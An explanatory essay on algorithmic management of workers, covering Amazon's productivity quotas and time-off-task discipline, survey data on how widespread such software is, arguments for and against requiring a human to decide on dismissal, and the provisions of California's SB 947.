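# Algorithmic management of workers and the case for keeping a human boss in the loop

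## How software assigns, measures and disciplines work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, fully or partly, tasks that managers used to do, such as assigning work, monitoring it and evaluating the people who do it. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, define it in almost the same words for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and note that the software may include artificial intelligence. Simpler software also counts. For example, a spreadsheet is enough to flag every packer who handles fewer than 100 boxes an hour.

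Legislators, employers and unions disagree about what to do about algorithmic management. One camp would require a person to make any decision to dismiss or discipline a worker. Another would let employers choose their tools, subject to existing laws on dismissal, discrimination and safety. A third thinks requiring human approval would do little as long as software sets the pace of work and workers have no say in it.

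The term "algorithmic management" comes from research on ride-hailing. In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published *Working with Machines*, a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. These drivers rarely dealt with a human supervisor. An app offered them rides, gave them seconds to accept each one, tracked how often they accepted, collected passengers' star ratings, and could cut off drivers whose acceptance rates or ratings fell. Alessio Bertolini, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Euronews (2025) that the practice has existed in some capacity since the 1990s. In *Regulating AI at Work*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl traces its spread from gig work into shops, warehouses and healthcare. The term entered EU law only in 2024, in a directive on platform work, according to The Progressive Post's *Algorithmic management in Europe* (2025).

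### The functions, from rota to dismissal

The software's first task is to allocate work. A ride-hailing app offers a trip to a nearby driver, a shop's system turns a forecast of customers into a rota, and a home-care system turns a list of clients into a round of visits. Workers can also gain from this. The telecoms company BT built a system to share out repair jobs among its mobile workers, and according to Adams-Prassl, it involved those workers in the design, made the savings it had hoped for and left them some input into their own schedules.

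Software can also set quotas, which are required amounts of work per unit of time, with consequences for falling short. Most of the public evidence on these quotas concerns Amazon. Much of it comes from a December 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's HELP Committee, which is responsible for labour. The staff interviewed workers and obtained company documents. Workers described expected rates as high as 350 items an hour for placing goods on shelves, 450 for picking them off again, and 600, or one every six seconds, for sealing small packages in a machine. Others reported shelving rates of 220 or 250. The workers were not a random sample. Some had a limit on the average time between scans, which was 13 seconds for one worker and seven for another.

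Amazon denies having quotas of this kind. California's labour commissioner fined it nearly $6 million in 2024 for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. The company appealed, and its spokeswoman said that "we don't have fixed quotas" and that Amazon judges individuals over a long period against the performance of the whole site (Fortune, 2024). Amazon told the Senate committee that it compares each eligible worker's week with the weeks of others doing the same job in the same building, and that the slowest 5 per cent may face discipline. That threshold isn't fixed, because it rises when the slowest workers speed up, but 20 of every 400 packers will always fall below it, however fast all 400 work. An internal document from 2020 included a second condition, that the worker's rate also be half the expected rate or less, which would spare most of the 20. The committee could not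 establish whether Amazon still applies that condition.

Software measures work using data collected by monitoring workers. Handheld scanners track warehouse workers, and phones track drivers. Office software can log keystrokes, calls and emails. In the United States, a 2016 federal law required states to introduce electronic logging of when and where each home care visit under the public Medicaid programme begins and ends. Professionals who work through online platforms are the most closely monitored. Three-quarters of respondents to a survey by two EU agencies reported constant time tracking and half reported screen surveillance, according to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026).

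Rating turns the record into a score or a rank. One Amazon packer photographed a message on her screen in which a manager told her that she had packed 262.54 boxes an hour since six that morning and ranked eighth out of 63. On platforms, customers' star ratings serve much of the same purpose.

Platforms can discipline workers by deactivating them, which means suspending or closing their accounts and so cutting off their access to work on the platform. Drivers in several countries have gone to court over deactivation. Ordinary employers issue warnings and then dismiss the worker. Amazon's managers record these steps in a program called ADAPT (Associate Development and Performance Tracker), which covers productivity, quality, safety and behaviour, according to Fairwork (2024), a research project on working conditions.

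### From a scan to a dismissal notice

An invented example, with illustrative numbers, shows how these functions work together. A packer works a ten-hour shift with an hour of breaks, so nine hours count. Each time she scans a box, the scanner stores her badge number, her station and the time to the second. Her quota is 100 boxes an hour. The software also adds up every gap of five minutes or more between scans and labels the total "time off task", meaning minutes with no recorded work.

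On 3 March she scans 810 boxes in nine hours. That is 90 an hour, or one every 40 seconds, and the required rate is one every 36 seconds. The timestamps contain three long gaps of 9, 12 and 14 minutes, which add up to 35 minutes off task. The data don't show that she walked to the toilet during the first gap, that a supervisor stopped to talk to her during the second, or that the conveyor jammed during the third.

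Under her employer's rules, a shift fails if her rate is below 95 or her time off task reaches 30 minutes. The first failed shift in any twelve months generates a warning, the second a final warning, and the third a dismissal notice.

| Shift | Boxes scanned | Boxes per hour | Time off task | Document generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 810 | 90 | 35 min | First warning |
| 14 April | 873 | 97 | 31 min | Final warning |
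| 9 June | 837 | 93 | 12 min | Dismissal notice |

In April she packed fast enough but went over the limit for time off task by one minute. In June she had few gaps but packed too slowly. In March the gaps counted against her twice, because they put her over the limit for time off task and also lowered her rate. Excluding those 35 minutes, she packed 96 boxes an hour, which passes. If a manager had excused only the 14 minutes when the conveyor was jammed, she would have passed on time off task, with 21 minutes, but still failed on rate. Taking those 14 minutes out of her working time as well would have raised her rate only to about 92, which is still too low.

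Amazon has used similar rules. Under its *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), written for managers at its Staten Island warehouse and put online by the British campaign group Foxglove, a worker with 30 to 59 minutes off task in a day received a first written warning. A second such day within twelve months brought a final warning, and a third day of 30 minutes or more brought termination. A worker could therefore be fired for a total of 90 minutes off task over three shifts, or immediately for two hours in a single day. The guidelines are undated, but their five-minute gap matches a definition that Amazon gave members of Congress in November 2020 and has since replaced.

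People reviewed the number before a worker received the letter. A manager used the tool to find the "top offender" on the shift, held what Amazon calls a "seek to understand" conversation, subtracted time lost to genuine obstacles and obtained approval from human resources. Workers with 90 days' service could appeal either to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers or to the head of the site. The letter was a template with blanks for the date and the minutes.

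### The Baltimore letter

In April 2019, the technology site The Verge published a letter from an Amazon lawyer about a man who was contesting his dismissal. The lawyer had sent it the previous September to the National Labor Relations Board, a US agency that hears workers' complaints against employers. Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*, reported that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at one site for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018. The site was in Baltimore, and the number fired was about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the workforce there, according to CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers*. Amazon confirmed that number in a statement carried by Basic Income Today's *Amazon's warehouse-worker tracking system can automatically pick people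 to fire*, and added that such terminations had been falling.

News coverage focused on a statement by Amazon's outside lawyer that the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fires its employees, and told CBS News that managers can intervene. It also told the Seattle radio station KUOW, for the story *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, that the lawyer was wrong about the system's power to decide and that the company was correcting the record with the labour board.

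The two versions are closer than they sound. KUOW reports that the lawyer also wrote that managers could stop a warning if the worker's explanation satisfied them. In both versions, software produced the document and a person could stop it. How often anyone did so matters most, but neither CBS News nor KUOW gives a count. If managers read all 300 files and let them through, they made those decisions on the software's evidence, but if nobody read the files, the power to override had no effect.

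Later documents show more human involvement and a great many warnings. Elinfonet, citing the news site Motherboard, reports Amazon's statement that fewer than 1 per cent of its terminations in 2019 were for time off task or low rates. Truthout reported that, according to court papers, the Staten Island warehouse issued some 13,000 disciplinary notices in one year to a workforce of about 5,300. The two figures are compatible, because the notices covered every kind of offence and most warnings do not end in dismissal.

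By 2024, Amazon was describing a looser rule to the Senate committee. "Unknown idle time" now begins to count once a worker has spent a total of 30 minutes either logged out without a valid reason or logged in but inactive, and "time off task" begins after an hour of that. In one December 2023 entry applying the rule, the software had recorded 48 idle minutes for an employee, who explained that he had needed the restroom several times. His manager subtracted 14 minutes from the software's total for the walk there and back, checked that the restroom had been open, and decided to issue a first written warning for the other 34.

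### Three degrees of reliance

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, flag or recommendation that either determines a decision about a worker or helps a person make it. This definition applies however much the employer relies on the output, but proposals to regulate these systems often depend on the degree of reliance.

If the software sends the packer's notice of 9 June and cancels her badge with no human judgement in between, the employer has relied solely on the output. If a manager opens the file, sees three failed shifts and signs, a person has made the decision, but mainly on the basis of the output, so this is primary reliance. The manager might instead treat the flag as a reason to investigate, talk to the packer, check the maintenance log, find the jam in March and consider the packer's four years of good work. The software has then only informed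 the decision, even if the manager still dismisses her.

The packer may receive the same letter in all three cases, which makes the differences hard to police. A system can also move from one case to another. In July 2026 Business Insider reported that managers kept overriding software that Amazon is testing to assign staff to different parts of its warehouses. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, relays their complaint that the system missed context and pulled people away from areas that urgently needed them. Amazon's planners, however, wrote that recommendations were necessary but insufficient unless the system also enforced constraints, and that enforcement was the final goal for 2026, according to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation.

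Amazon disputes the story's premise. It says the pilot covers a small number of US sites, that managers there still make the final staffing decisions, and that the planning document is an early one. The software deals with staffing, and no one has reported that it disciplines anyone. Still, the episode shows how little would have to change for the software's advice to become instruction, since managers could keep the same job and the same screen and lose only the button.

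### How common it is

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on what one counts. The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries and counted a firm as using it if its manager reported at least one of 15 tools. Four of these tools instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules. Seven monitor them, for example by tracking their working time, speed, location or tone on calls. The other four evaluate them by setting targets, rewarding or sanctioning performance, or keeping a leaderboard.

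| Share of managers whose firms have such tools | Any tool | Instruct | Monitor | Evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The OECD's definition includes collecting data about workers even if no program processes it, so a firm with only electronic timekeeping could qualify. The OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth. American firms would also stand out under a narrower definition, because 76 per cent of US managers report ten or more of the 15 tools, according to the OECD, while European firms most often have three to five. Across all six countries, only 14 per cent of firms use software to sanction poor performance, the tool closest to dismissal, while 23 per cent use it to reward good performance.

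EU researchers surveyed workers instead and found lower rates. They interviewed over 70,000 people across all member states in 2024 and 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, published the results in a brief, *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025). The brief distinguishes monitoring from algorithmic management, which it defines as the use of programmed procedures to coordinate labour. Automated systems allocate working time for 24 per cent of EU workers and tasks for 21 per cent. Other forms of algorithmic management are much less common. Monitoring is more widespread. Automated systems record the hours of 37 per cent of workers, and cameras monitor the activities of 14 per cent.

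The OECD survey's firm-level figure of 79 per cent is consistent with the EU survey's worker-level figure of 24 per cent. A company that schedules one department by software counts in full as an adopter in the OECD survey, but only the people in that department would answer yes in the EU survey. The EU numbers are therefore the better guide to how many people work under such systems.

Algorithmic management has moved far from its origins. Automatic direction of work is most common in transport, and is also common in health and manufacturing. Automatic evaluation is most common in finance, retail and wholesale, hospitality and information technology, and clerical workers experience it more than any other group.

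The newest figure is harder to interpret because it does not measure AI use and algorithmic management separately. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a Eurobarometer poll of October 2026 in which 42 per cent of small and mid-sized EU companies reported using AI or algorithmic management, and 36 per cent named performance monitoring among their current uses.

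### What a strict human boss already did

Hard quotas and close measurement are more than a century old. In the 1880s the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing machinists with a stopwatch. He timed each motion in a job, used the total to set a day's task, and had the task and the time allowed written on an instruction card. A packer at an Amazon warehouse near St Louis told the Senate committee about the same kind of card, which gave her the seconds for every step and 37 seconds for the whole box. Taylor also devised a piece rate that paid workers who met the task more for every piece than workers who missed it, so no foreman had to decide whom to penalize. Workers at the Watertown Arsenal in Massachusetts went on strike over the stopwatch in 1911, and Congress later barred it from army workshops.

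Quotas and penalties based on numbers are old, but continuous measurement is newer. Taylor's clerks timed a job for a while and then left, and a piece-rate system needed only a count at the end of the day. A pieceworker who rested for ten minutes could make up the time or accept a little less pay. The scanner records the rest itself, which led employers to treat pausing as an offence separate from low output.

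Uniform rules are also old, but they now reach further. A piece rate covered everyone on the same job in a factory. The Senate committee obtained a performance spreadsheet whose internal references suggest that managers use it at more than 60 Amazon sites. When a company redefines time off task at that scale, it changes the standing of thousands of workers overnight, and any mistake in the definition affects them all. But a common rule gives a foreman with a grudge less room to act on it, and US managers in the OECD survey commonly believed that the tools reduce bias. Managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think that the tools had no effect on bias or increased it.

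Secrecy is more of a break with the past. Employers might not explain how they set a piece rate, but workers had to know the rate for it to make them work faster. Fairwork describes an Amazon worker, Aleah, who has to keep up an acceptable pace to avoid discipline and does not really know how the company calculates her rate. But secrecy depends more on the employer than on the software. Amazon says employees can look up their performance whenever they wish, and the Senate committee's staff saw expected rates written on a whiteboard.

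A human boss can excuse a worker's bad day, but a program makes only the exceptions someone has written into it. Many employers keep a manager on hand to make other exceptions, as Amazon did on Staten Island, but those managers have targets of their own. One told the committee that she had to single out the slowest workers on every shift and press them to speed up. She said this troubled her: "What if that person's having a bad day?" Discretion does not always favour the worker. When Amazon suspended discipline for speed in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, its warehouse managers wrote more warnings for behaviour, attendance and safety.

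The last difference, that managers may be unable to explain a decision, has the least precedent in Taylor's workshops, where a foreman could point to the card. Of the managers in the OECD survey who use these tools, 27 per cent said they could not follow the logic of a decision or recommendation, and 28 per cent said it was unclear who answers for a wrong one. Most managers reported neither problem, and a rule like "30 minutes off task" is easy to explain. Scores that a program derives from many inputs are harder to explain, especially when an outside vendor built the program. Adams-Prassl warns that managers may not understand the tools they have bought. A manager who cannot tell why a worker's score fell cannot explain to her how to raise it, and has no good basis for overruling it.

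## The case for requiring a human to decide on firing and discipline

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on software when firing or disciplining workers. He had vetoed an earlier version the year before. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, called it the No Robo Bosses Act and said in a press release, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around." Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation that sponsored the bill, added that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI". When Newsom signed, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory for "human control over this technology".

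The European Parliament and the EU's member governments had already adopted a similar rule for platform workers. Under their 2024 directive, a decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account "shall be taken by a human being". Some of the directive's ideas came from Oxford. In 2023 Adams-Prassl and four colleagues published a blueprint for regulating algorithmic management that would prohibit automated termination and require "meaningful human involvement" in every dismissal. The directive enacted several elements of it, according to Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*

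Supporters tend to give five reasons together: a person can consider the circumstances, answer for the decision, listen to the worker, treat her with dignity and slow the process down. Separating these reasons is useful because accurate data, an explanation and an appeal would satisfy some of them without a human decision-maker.

### The locked gate

Stephen Normandin drove for several years for Amazon Flex, which uses contract drivers for same-day deliveries. According to a post on the UK Labour Law Blog (2021), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, his rating plummeted after he couldn't get into gated communities and lockers, customers didn't respond, and the company gave him little help. Amazon then ended his contract by email. He appealed but never spoke to anyone. He received a series of emails, each with a different name on it, and the last one said the company had already taken his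 difficulties into account.

Suppose a driver reaches a locked gate, the customer doesn't pick up the phone, and the parcel arrives a day late. The customer leaves the worst possible review, which pulls the driver's average below the minimum, and the software closes his account. A right to correct false data would not help him, because the customer really was unhappy, the delivery time is right, and the software calculated the average correctly.

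Sen. Jerry McNerney's office cites people fired by mistake, and better data would prevent many such mistakes. The locked gate case is harder because nobody made a mistake.

### Circumstances missing from the data

The driver's record has no field for gates, but a manager who phoned him would learn about the gate in a minute. The UK Labour Law Blog post argues that British law on unfair dismissal already requires something like that call, because an employer needs reasonable grounds for a dismissal and data can only be the start of an investigation. Another Flex driver, Lira, sometimes queued for an hour at the depot to collect her packages, so she was behind schedule before her first delivery. The post concludes that a person must hear explanations like hers. But this law protects only employees, so drivers like Lira and Normandin would first have to prove they are employees.

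An engineer might answer that the company should add the missing field. If drivers could report a locked gate and the software ignored reviews of those deliveries, every driver would benefit, including those who would never appeal. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes this argument more generally in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He writes that if a system lacks a relevant input, the remedy is to improve the system, and that correcting cases one at a time may delay that improvement.

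That works for gates, because the company now knows about them. It works less well for a flooded road or a street closed for a parade, and no designer can list every such obstacle. Someone has to be able to hear an excuse that nobody foresaw. In practice that has meant a person, but a language model can now read a driver's explanation and ask him for a photograph of the gate. So this argument supports requiring an open-ended hearing before the dismissal takes effect, though not necessarily one held by a human.

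### Someone to answer for the decision

Most employers buy their management software from other companies. Adams-Prassl and his co-authors warn in the 2023 blueprint that this spreads responsibility for a dismissal to the vendors, while employment law is based on the assumption that a manager made the decision. The driver's employer could blame the company that built the rating system, and that company could blame the customer, who had no idea that someone could lose his work over one review.

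Legislators can solve much of this without requiring a human to decide, by making the employer liable for whatever its software does. British law comes close to this for employees, because an employer has to show a tribunal its main reason for a dismissal. An employer that can't or won't explain how its software reached the recommendation risks losing the case.

When a human decides, the worker or a tribunal can question someone who knows the case. Putting a manager's name on the decision is not enough, as Normandin's emails show. It can also be unfair to the manager if she takes the blame for a score she could not check. The blueprint discusses making reviewers more liable for failures so that they pay attention, but it also calls for legal protection against retaliation for reviewers who overrule the software. These aims conflict, because a manager who fears blame for keeping a bad worker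 has a reason to follow the score. Making the employer liable avoids that problem and achieves most of the accountability that a human decision-maker is meant to provide.

### Reasons from someone who can be persuaded

This argument combines two demands, one for an explanation and one for a listener who might change the outcome. Software can provide the explanation by showing the driver his average, the minimum and the review that took him below it. The UK Labour Law Blog post accepts that employers could easily automate such disclosures. People are not always better at explaining themselves. Huq points out that officials often give no reasons at all, for example when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

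But a perfect explanation would only tell the driver that he lost his work over one late parcel. He needs someone who can hear about the gate and reopen his account. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to rules for whole systems. They model it on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Under the version of such a right in the Oxford blueprint, a worker could get written reasons, discuss them with a competent person who has authority, add facts, and ask for human review. The employer would have to correct the decision if the facts, circumstances or reasons behind it proved "erroneous or unlawful". This still might not help the driver, because the facts in his file are correct and he would have to argue that one late parcel was a bad reason to close his account.

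Huq doubts that individual appeals make things better overall. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The refusal stood until one conscientious official looked into it. He then imagines an Elizabeth Taylor who was correctly refused assistance but appeals anyway. Reviewers can't reliably tell the two cases apart, and he expects wealth, education and class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case.

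Some drivers would lie about locked gates. But an employer can check where the driver's phone was, how long he waited and whether other drivers had trouble at the same address. Wrongly believing a driver also means only that a few more parcels arrive late, whereas the same mistake in a bail hearing, Huq's own example, can lead to a violent crime.

Reasons and an appeal therefore meet most of this demand, provided the appeal comes before the driver loses his income. They are not enough when he has no new fact to offer. He might admit that he could have phoned the customer twice, and ask his manager to weigh one bad day against four good years. Huq would call this a request for mercy, which he says no one can have a right to because it is discretionary. But the driver could be asking for a proportionate penalty, which is an ordinary part of fair discipline. Someone then has to judge what he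 deserves, and that is a much stronger reason to involve a person.

### Dignity

Gonzalez asked Newsom to "protect the dignity of work". Adams-Prassl and his co-authors likewise write that management without human agency risks alienating workers and violating their dignity. Of the five arguments, this one most clearly supports requiring a human to decide, because a machine would still have taken away the driver's livelihood even if his employer had used flawless data, given clear reasons and offered a quick automated appeal.

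Huq objects that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also thinks dignity may be a reason to prefer a machine. A person who appears before an official has to let a powerful stranger examine her failings, and the stranger may be hurried or, unlike software, may dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged". Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. His examples include eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who use it are apparently more likely to return to the site than those who never have a dispute.

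These examples involve people seeking help or settling a purchase, which is not much like being fired. Huq also suggests that the wish for a human may be a habit our children won't share. He may be right, but a law passed now applies to workers who do mind. The California Federation of Labor Unions says polls show strong support for its AI bills across the political spectrum. Popularity does not prove a moral claim, but it matters in practice. Shany (2023), examining whether a human decision should be a human right, lists broad political support among the grounds on which lawmakers have justified new rights.

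The harder problem for supporters is that being fired by a human may be just as insulting. The driver resents losing his work without anyone caring whether the delay was his fault, and a manager who signs the notice without reading it shows no more care. Other workers may prefer not to talk to the boss at all. Dignity therefore supports giving workers an optional right to have a person consider their case attentively more than it supports requiring a manager to sign every file.

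### Slowing dismissal down

Once software can write and send dismissal letters, sending three hundred costs an employer little more than sending one. Requiring a person to decide each case makes mass dismissal expensive again and may discourage careless dismissals. Huq describes the right to a human decision as a kind of friction, and acknowledges that keeping a person involved in drone strikes, for instance, might limit their number.

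How much a human decision-maker slows down firing depends on how long they spend on each case. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) reports that officials in Nevada planned to use AI to cut the time needed for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee still reviewing and signing each one. If managers spent three hours on each of the roughly 300 dismissals at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, they would need 900 hours in total, compared with 25 hours at five minutes each, though a human would decide every case either way.

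Friction is the weakest of the five arguments for insisting on a human. Notice periods, severance pay or a monthly cap on dismissals would also slow an employer down, and severance pay would at least leave the driver with some money. Delay alone helps him only if someone uses the time to find out about the gate.

### Huq's case for a better machine

These replies don't fully answer Huq, who rejects the right to a human decision altogether. He notes that people design every automated system, choose its data and set its goals, so the right can only mean human involvement after the system has classified someone. He argues that machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do, and that people who overrule them tend to add errors. For example, after the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew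 sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Studies of probation officers found that their overrides made risk scores less accurate.

Huq thinks stories like Catherine Taylor's mislead because they draw attention to one wrongful decision and away from the total number a system produces. He suggests that people are owed a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning, at a minimum, a decision from a tool that avoids flawed training data and meets the industry's usual standards of performance. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

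Huq is writing about governments, and his solution depends on someone testing the system and repairing it. An employer has less reason to do that. If drivers lose their accounts because of locked gates and the company is unharmed, it can leave the rating system as it is. Appeals may then be the only way anyone outside the company discovers the fault. Huq concedes that individual reviews can help diagnose problems with a system.

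A more basic difficulty is that a well-calibrated rating could still be unfair. Suppose the driver's usual route is full of gated estates, and the software correctly predicts that he will keep getting bad reviews. Improving the prediction would only make the company more confident in dismissing him. He objects that he doesn't deserve to lose his work, and the accuracy of the forecast has no bearing on that.

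Huq thinks machine learning is good at prediction but poorly suited to questions of cause, and unsuited to ethical judgments for the foreseeable future. Dismissing the driver involves both, since someone has to establish why the parcel was late and decide whether to hold it against him. Huq also argues that penalties deter only when the evidence behind them depends on what the person did. He is discussing statistical evidence, but the point applies equally to the driver's rating. If a locked gate lowers the rating however well he works, punishing him for it can't make him work better.

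In 2020, Huq expected machines to improve at causal questions, perhaps within a decade, so supporters should rely on the ethical limit instead. Solove and Matsumi (2023) defend a similar limit in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They reject the common argument that human judgment is so flawed that machines must improve on it, and say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

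These replies show that dismissal requires a kind of judgment that Huq would not give to a machine, but evidence is still needed on whether managers exercise it well.

### Adams-Prassl's doubts

Adams-Prassl, the best-known academic supporter of a ban on automated dismissal, has since become sceptical of the broader right in EU data protection law, which covers loans and healthcare as well as jobs. In February 2025 he told colleagues at New York University that he was wondering "whether such a right should exist at all". He argued that a rule that broad will be either too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to suit every setting. He also warned that human intervention can be counterproductive, citing the "MABA-MABA trap", a term from Crootof, Kaminski and Price for the mistake of assuming that combining people and machines will bring out the strengths of both.

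By September 2026 he had become firmer, concluding in the abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) that the right "has failed on all counts", from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He would rather involve people before, after and above the loop. In the blueprint's terms, that means consulting workers before an employer introduces a system, letting them challenge its decisions afterwards, and regularly assessing its effects on the whole workforce.

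Adams-Prassl has not clearly abandoned the ban on automated dismissal. In his 2025 outline, he suggested that legislators could still prohibit the automation of specific decisions, such as ending an employment contract. He keeps the ban "in all circumstances" in his 2026 policy blueprint. He can consistently reject a general right and keep a narrow ban. But if a human in the loop protects neither accuracy nor dignity in general, supporters of the narrow ban have to explain why dismissal is different.

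### Why dismissal and not the rota

The 2023 blueprint gives three reasons for singling out dismissal. Dismissal harms workers more than any other decision an employer makes. It happens at an identifiable moment, because the law already needs a date for final pay and notice. Exceptions in EU data protection law also leave it unclear whether an employer may automate it. The blueprint keeps the list of decisions that require a human short, on the expectation that managers will rubber-stamp decisions if the law sends them too many.

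The Californian law also covers discipline. Patrick Briône went further in a report for Acas, the British workplace advisory body, recommending that "a human manager should always have final responsibility for any workplace decisions", according to the UK Labour Law Blog.

There is a good case for requiring a human to decide on discipline as well as firing. At Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, dismissal for time off task usually followed two warnings. If software issues such warnings alone, the manager who decides on the dismissal would rely on a record that no one has checked. The time needed for human review is considerable but manageable. Spending half an hour on each of the 13,000 notices that the warehouse issued in a year would take 6,500 hours, or between three and four full-time jobs at a site with thousands of workers. A less time-consuming rule would let software issue the warnings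 but require whoever decides on dismissal to re-examine them.

Task allocation differs from firing and discipline because of its volume. A warehouse worker picking 450 items an hour gets a new instruction every eight seconds, and no manager could review each one. Most of these instructions do little harm individually. The harm comes from the pace and pattern of thousands of them, which a person looking at one instruction would never see. Consultation and regular assessments of the whole system suit that problem better than human review of each instruction.

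Scheduling is harder to leave out, because a worker can lose a livelihood through the rota as well as through a dismissal letter. The blueprint itself notes that automated scores can lead to fewer hours or worse-paid work. The European directive extends its rule to any decision of "equivalent detriment". The line is therefore defensible if legislators draw it by the effect on the worker's livelihood, so that a lasting cut in hours counts as well as a dismissal. Otherwise, an employer could stop offering the driver routes but leave his account open, and no human would have to make the decision.

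## What the laws requiring a human decision-maker demand

California's new act, SB 947, applies when an employer makes "a disciplinary or termination decision", so a manager who gives a worker fewer shifts because software ranked her low can say he neither disciplined nor fired her. The EU's Platform Work Directive does cover such cuts, but only for people who work through platforms. EU data protection law protects every worker against automated decisions that seriously affect her, but not if a person has a real part in the decision.

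### Who and what SB 947 covers

The act takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), it applies to public and private employers. It defines an employer as anyone who employs people or controls their wages, hours or working conditions, even through an agent, so a company can't avoid the act by hiring through a labour contractor.

However, the worker has to be an employee, so a Californian driver in Stephen Normandin's position would first have to prove that the company employed him. That would often be hard, because Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, treats most of the state's app-based drivers as independent contractors.

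The act covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that assists or replaces a person's judgement. It excludes calculators, databases and other compilations of data. A program that predicts from dozens of inputs which workers will perform badly is clearly covered. The packer's employer in the earlier example could argue that its system is not, because the software only divides boxes by hours and compares the result with 95. The packer could answer that "failed shift" is a classification, and that the software produces a dismissal notice after the third one. If the employer won, the act would not cover the crudest systems, which are least able to take account of a worker's circumstances.

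The act doesn't apply where a federal law or contract on aircraft development, defence or space makes the software necessary. A union can also waive the act in a collective agreement if the agreement sets pay and conditions and "provides protection from algorithmic management". The act doesn't define that protection, so its strength will depend on the union's bargaining power.

### A ban and a duty to corroborate

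One of McNerney's examples shows what the ban on sole reliance is meant to prevent. A software developer in California lost his job because of an error in his employer's data, and the system then locked him out of the office and his workstation without anyone intervening. He missed three weeks of paid work before the company resolved it, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators.

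Such cases are probably a minority. The same analysis cites a 2025 survey by the careers site ResumeBuilder, which the bill's union sponsor also cited. In it, 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and 20 per cent of those managers let it make final decisions with no human input. That is about 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, and the decisions included raises as well as dismissals. So for most employers, the rules on primary reliance will matter more than the ban.

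When an employer relies primarily on the software's output, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use managers' evaluations, the personnel file, the employee's work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses, but may instead use the data that produced the output.

That alternative greatly weakens the duty. On 9 June, the packer failed a shift for the third time because she packed 93 boxes an hour. Her manager could open the scanner log, find 837 boxes, divide by nine hours and get 93. He would have corroborated the output without speaking to her or learning that a conveyor jam had contributed to her first warning.

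CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, interprets the duty more strictly in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), telling clients that someone will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute doesn't go that far, since it lists those items as what supporting information "may include" and offers them as an alternative to the original data. Cautious employers may follow the firm's advice anyway, which would benefit their workers.

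The employer may not use the output for discipline or dismissal if it can't corroborate the output, or if the reviewer concludes that the output is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". The word "incomplete" could help workers most. The packer's rate in March was accurate but left out the jam, and a reviewer who knew about the jam could reject the figure as incomplete. However, the act doesn't require the reviewer to look for what the data left out, and it doesn't stop the employer from dismissing the packer on other evidence.

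### What the employee learns, and what a breach costs

An employer that relied primarily on software for a decision about an employee must give her a separate written notice, in plain language, when it informs her of the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output, name a person she can contact, and mention the ban on retaliation. If she asks, the employer must also give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the software used.

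The act gives her no right to see the reviewer's evidence or to appeal. The contact person must be human but needs no authority to change anything. An employer could meet this part of the act with replies as unhelpful as those Normandin received.

California's labour commissioner may investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors may sue. The penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that broke the rule in 300 dismissals, the number at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, would owe $150,000 if each counted as one violation. The commissioner's 2024 fine against Amazon over written quotas was about 40 times as large. Officials who go to court can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement as another remedy, and this would usually be worth more to the employee than the fine.

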